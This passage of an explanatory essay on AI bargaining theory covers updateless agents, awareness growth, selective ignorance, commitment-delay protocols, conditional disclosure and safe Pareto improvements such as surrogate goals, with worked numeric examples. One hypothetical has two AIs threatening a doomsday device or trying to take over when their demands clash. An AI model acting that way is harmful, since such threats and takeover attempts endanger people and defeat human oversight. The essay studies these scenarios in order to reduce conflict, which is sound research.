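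The coin could be replaced with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has the same reason to adopt the policy of paying. If it calculates the digit and lets its choice depend on the answer, it loses the advantage of that policy. But knowing more mathematics has many other uses, and the agent can't foresee them all.

One reader proposed a compromise in which the agent is updateless about what it observes but accepts the results of its own calculations. The reader argued that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly and would lose only in rare situations. But the AI in the 9-and-1 game calculated the human's number, so it would still write 1 under this compromise. Soto also doubted that observation and calculation can be cleanly separated, and that other agents would refrain from exploiting agents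 that accept their own calculations.

It is also unclear whether strongly updateless agents or agents that update would do better in the long run. Soto compares strongly updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on the bet with the highest expected winnings and eventually go broke. Agents that update avoid ruinous conflicts but may gradually lose their resources to exploiters.

### When a new possibility comes up

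An agent can also fix its policy before it has thought of some important possibility. "Awareness growth" means coming to conceive of something one had not considered at all, and it differs from ordinary updating. Someone who thinks that tomorrow will be either rainy or dry can revise those probabilities on seeing clouds. But if it has never occurred to them that it might snow, all their probability is on rain and dry weather. Conditionalisation can't move any of it to snow, so they have to construct a new prior.

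Alice, who follows open-minded updatelessness, did this when an oncoming car first made her think of crazy drivers. The table compares her with an Alice who never revises her policy and one who always best-responds. As before, p is the probability she decides she should have assigned to crazy drivers at the start.

| | Against a sane driver | Against a crazy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0 | −10 |
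| Always best-responds | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, p below 10% | 0 | −10 |
| Open-minded, p above 10% | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice acts like whichever of the other two does better at that value of p. If p is 5%, she averages −0.5, while the best-responder gets −1. If p is 20%, she gets −1, while the Alice who never revises averages −2.

The people who proposed this agent accept that a sane driver can still exploit her when p is above 10%, because no rule can always prevent such exploitation while following the best policy under the revised prior.

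Much therefore depends on how Alice chooses p. If she divides her probability equally among the types of driver she can think of, p becomes 50%, and any sane driver can make her swerve by making her think of crazy ones. She would do better to ask how crazy drivers come about and how common they are likely to be. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular principle, keeps the old possibilities in their original proportions but doesn't specify how much probability to give the new one.

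A critic added that a crazy driver is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. If so, p has to include everyone who committed before finding out Alice's policy. As more drivers rush to commit, Alice becomes more likely to swerve, which gives drivers more reason to rush.

Judged by her revised prior, Alice has no reason to regret learning about crazy drivers. But if p turns out to be above 10%, she would do better against a sane driver who couldn't bring crazy drivers to her attention. Open-mindedness reduces the harm done by choosing a policy early and in ignorance, but there is still some information an agent is better off not receiving.

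### Studying bargaining but not the opponents

Kokotajlo has suggested that an agent could study cooperation and commitment in general, but put off thinking in detail about what particular adversaries might commit to until it had adopted a good bargaining strategy. It could also learn from history how well different ideas of fairness have worked between people from different cultures. Kokotajlo thinks this might mostly work if agents are smart enough to start doing it before they learn too much about each other.

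To follow this plan, the agent has to know what to avoid without having thought about it, which is possible up to a point. A juror can obey an instruction not to read about the trial without knowing what the newspapers have printed. An agent can similarly avoid simulating a particular opponent, reading its code, or estimating its demands.

General study can still reveal a lot about particular opponents. Someone who understands the demand game and knows that the other side expects them to best-respond can guess that it will demand 9. Soto points out that thinking about even basic incentives can give an agent information it would regret having. To judge that a subject is safe, the agent also has to predict roughly what it will find there, using what it already believes. Soto allows that an agent may be able to recognise some areas of thought as safe, in which case the plan could work well even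 without a perfect rule.

The other side also has to know about this ignorance, as it did with Column's blindfold. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that choose what to learn about each other's commitments before they bargain. Suppose one of them, Alice, wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob may commit to a high demand before she can, but only if he expects this to influence her. So until she can make her own commitment, Alice might close the channel through which she would learn of his, and show him that she has closed it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might try the same thing.

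The earlier example of committing now or waiting shows when this would be worthwhile. Committing now is worth 4.8. Waiting is worth 7.2 if the other side doesn't commit first and 2 if it does. If there is a 60% chance that the other side commits first, waiting is worth 4.08 on average, which is less than 4.8, so the agent should commit now.

Now suppose the agent closes the channel while it waits. If the other side commits anyway, their demands clash and the agent gets nothing. If closing the channel lowers the chance of a clash to 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76, and the agent can take its time. If the chance falls only to 40%, waiting is worth 4.32 and the agent should still hurry. So selective ignorance can give an agent time to think, but the information it avoids would still be dangerous to have.

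### Letting commitments cool

Agents could also agree on rules for making commitments. Under the proposed boomerang protocol, they would register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body. The rules are roughly as follows:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, whoever made the commitment submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Anyone else who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so there is no safe way to reveal it in advance.
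3. A decision may depend on what another agent decides only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

In the proposal's version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Without a delay, they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers, so he swerves and they both survive.

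A further rule lets Alice's decision depend on a later offer from Bob if both of them allow it. In the example, Bob offers to stop, declare Alice the braver driver and give her one point if she stops too. He then gets −1 instead of −20, and she gets 11 instead of 10.

Going first is still an advantage, since Alice's extra second is worth 30 points if Bob follows the expected pattern. But Bob might refuse to withdraw and hope that she will. If Alice keeps her commitment, she gets 10 if Bob withdraws and −100 if he doesn't. If she withdraws and swerves, she gets −20. She should therefore withdraw if she thinks the chance that Bob will insist is more than 27%. If Bob has a reputation for ruthlessness, he could win despite going second, and the proposal leaves open how to prevent this.

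The protocol assumes that everyone can agree on when each commitment was made and that nobody can easily make binding commitments elsewhere. Its proposer considers the second condition the hardest to meet. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to submit it in sealed form, making the announcement believable too early.

If the conditions hold, an agent no longer has to choose between committing early and thinking carefully, because it can register a hasty commitment, study the situation during the delay, and withdraw if the commitment was a mistake. Learning about the other side's commitment also helps Bob avoid a crash. He still loses to whoever registered first, so the protocol makes the race to register less dangerous but doesn't end it.

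### Showing secrets only to those who won't misuse them

Some agents avoid sharing information because the other side could use it against them. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their main example is a territorial dispute between two countries. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

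These invented figures show the problem. The territory is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 if they go to war. Country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it will accept a share of at least 0.6 if strong and at least 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that Country 2 is weak.

- If Country 1 offers 0.2, a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 averages 0.68.
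- If Country 1 offers 0.6, there is never a war, but Country 1 gets only 0.4.

Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and war breaks out whenever Country 2 is strong. In that war, Country 1 gets 0.2 on average and Country 2 gets 0.6. Both would prefer to split the territory, with 0.35 going to Country 1 and 0.65 to Country 2.

Suppose that if Country 1 launches a surprise attack on the weak point, it gains 0.1 and Country 2 loses 0.3, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. The weak point could be in either of two places, so Country 1 won't attack without more information. But if a strong Country 2 lets the inspectors in, it can expect an offer of 0.6 followed by an attack, which would leave it with only 0.3, so it prefers to fight.

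With conditional disclosure, Country 2 lets in the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to offer a strong opponent 0.65 and not to attack. This commitment makes it safe for Country 2 to reveal the information. Country 1 accepts because it gets 0.35 instead of 0.2 when its opponent is strong.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, equilibria can reach any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it. Each player judges this knowing its own private information but not the others'. In their construction, players who follow the agreement share their private information with one another. If one player deviates, the others punish it and withhold their information from it.

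They also describe computer programs that could carry this out. Each program checks whether the others would disclose and cooperate with it, which could lead to an endless series of checks. To prevent this, each program has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking. This makes the programs slightly exploitable. A player who departs from the agreement gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

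The agents must be able to verify each other's commitments and disclosed information. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems and human institutions cannot do this well enough. Letting others inspect a program may also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box where they can read each other's code but report only what the commitment devices decide. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

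When this works, an agent has one less reason to avoid private information, because it can bind itself not to misuse what it learns. It still has reason to avoid learning about others' commitments, because the players choose their devices at the same time and can still choose ones meant to produce different outcomes.

### Making a clash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements, such as replacing a real war with a simulated one, make a failure to agree less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* for players who have representatives play a game for them and can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play. The players make the improvement by changing the representatives' instructions.

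One way for an agent to learn freely without being exploited is to adopt a surrogate goal. The agent builds a successor that also cares about something that doesn't matter to the agent, such as whether anyone deletes a certain useless file. This is meant to lead extortionists to threaten the file instead of something the agent values. It works only if the successor gives in to threats against the file as often as the agent would have given in to threats against what it values.

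Suppose a company pays 70% of extortionists who threaten to burn down its warehouse. A fire costs the company 100 and the extortionist 1, while deleting a particular file would cost the extortionist only 0.9. If the company's successor also pays 70% of those who threaten to delete the file, extortionists do slightly better by threatening the file. The company still pays 70% of the time, but it no longer loses a warehouse when it refuses, which saves an average of 30 per threat.

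Agents can also agree to renegotiate if their demands clash. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the demands clash, both try to take over without any doomsday devices. Each agrees to renegotiate only if its opponent will too.

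An agreement like this can backfire if it changes what the agents demand. In the population of stubborn drivers and adapters, about one driver in ten was stubborn when a crash was worth −10, and the average payoff was 2.66. Suppose the drivers could replace real crashes with simulated ones worth 0. If their behaviour stayed the same, the average payoff would rise. But stubbornness would be less risky, so it would spread until two-thirds of the drivers were stubborn and the average payoff had fallen to 1.33.

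DiGiovanni considers two versions of the condition that joining mustn't lead the other side to demand more. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand whether or not its opponent joins. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as if it had known from the start that its opponent wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to join, but would have demanded 50% from a particular opponent if it had known that opponent wouldn't join. The agent meets the first condition but not the second. Which condition opponents would require is an open question.

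*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to join. Their method guarantees each side at least what it would have got by giving in completely. In a negotiation over 100 units with demands of 50 and 80, the side that asked for 50 would get at least 20, and the other at least 50. If the fallback gives them exactly these amounts, the side that asked for 80 can't increase its share by raising its demand to 90.

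But it wouldn't lose anything either, and the other side's share would fall to 10. Armstrong's proposal for settling disagreements about fairness had the same weakness. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the 2024 algorithms is open to exploitation because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally. He thinks a conditional offer would probably solve this.

The result also assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, and that they don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. The last assumption may fail if staying out makes an agent look tough. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this as one of three obstacles discussed in a later post. The other two are the temptation to demand more and the problem of choosing between rival improvements.

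For surrogate goals to work, an agent may also have to adopt them before making any other bargaining commitment. Developers might accidentally prevent an agent from adopting them at all. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war because nobody is left to give that approval.

Even agents that use safe Pareto improvements may have reasons to avoid learning too much. DiGiovanni notes that they might base their demands on crude facts, such as whether the other side uses these improvements at all, because they fear that relying on detailed information would leave them open to exploitation. Similarly, two AIs that each demand 60% could promise to back down if they learn that their demands clash, but each may keep its demand unconditional because it expects the other to exploit such a promise.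 A safe Pareto improvement would then make the clash less destructive, but it wouldn't give either AI a reason to learn the other's demand before committing.
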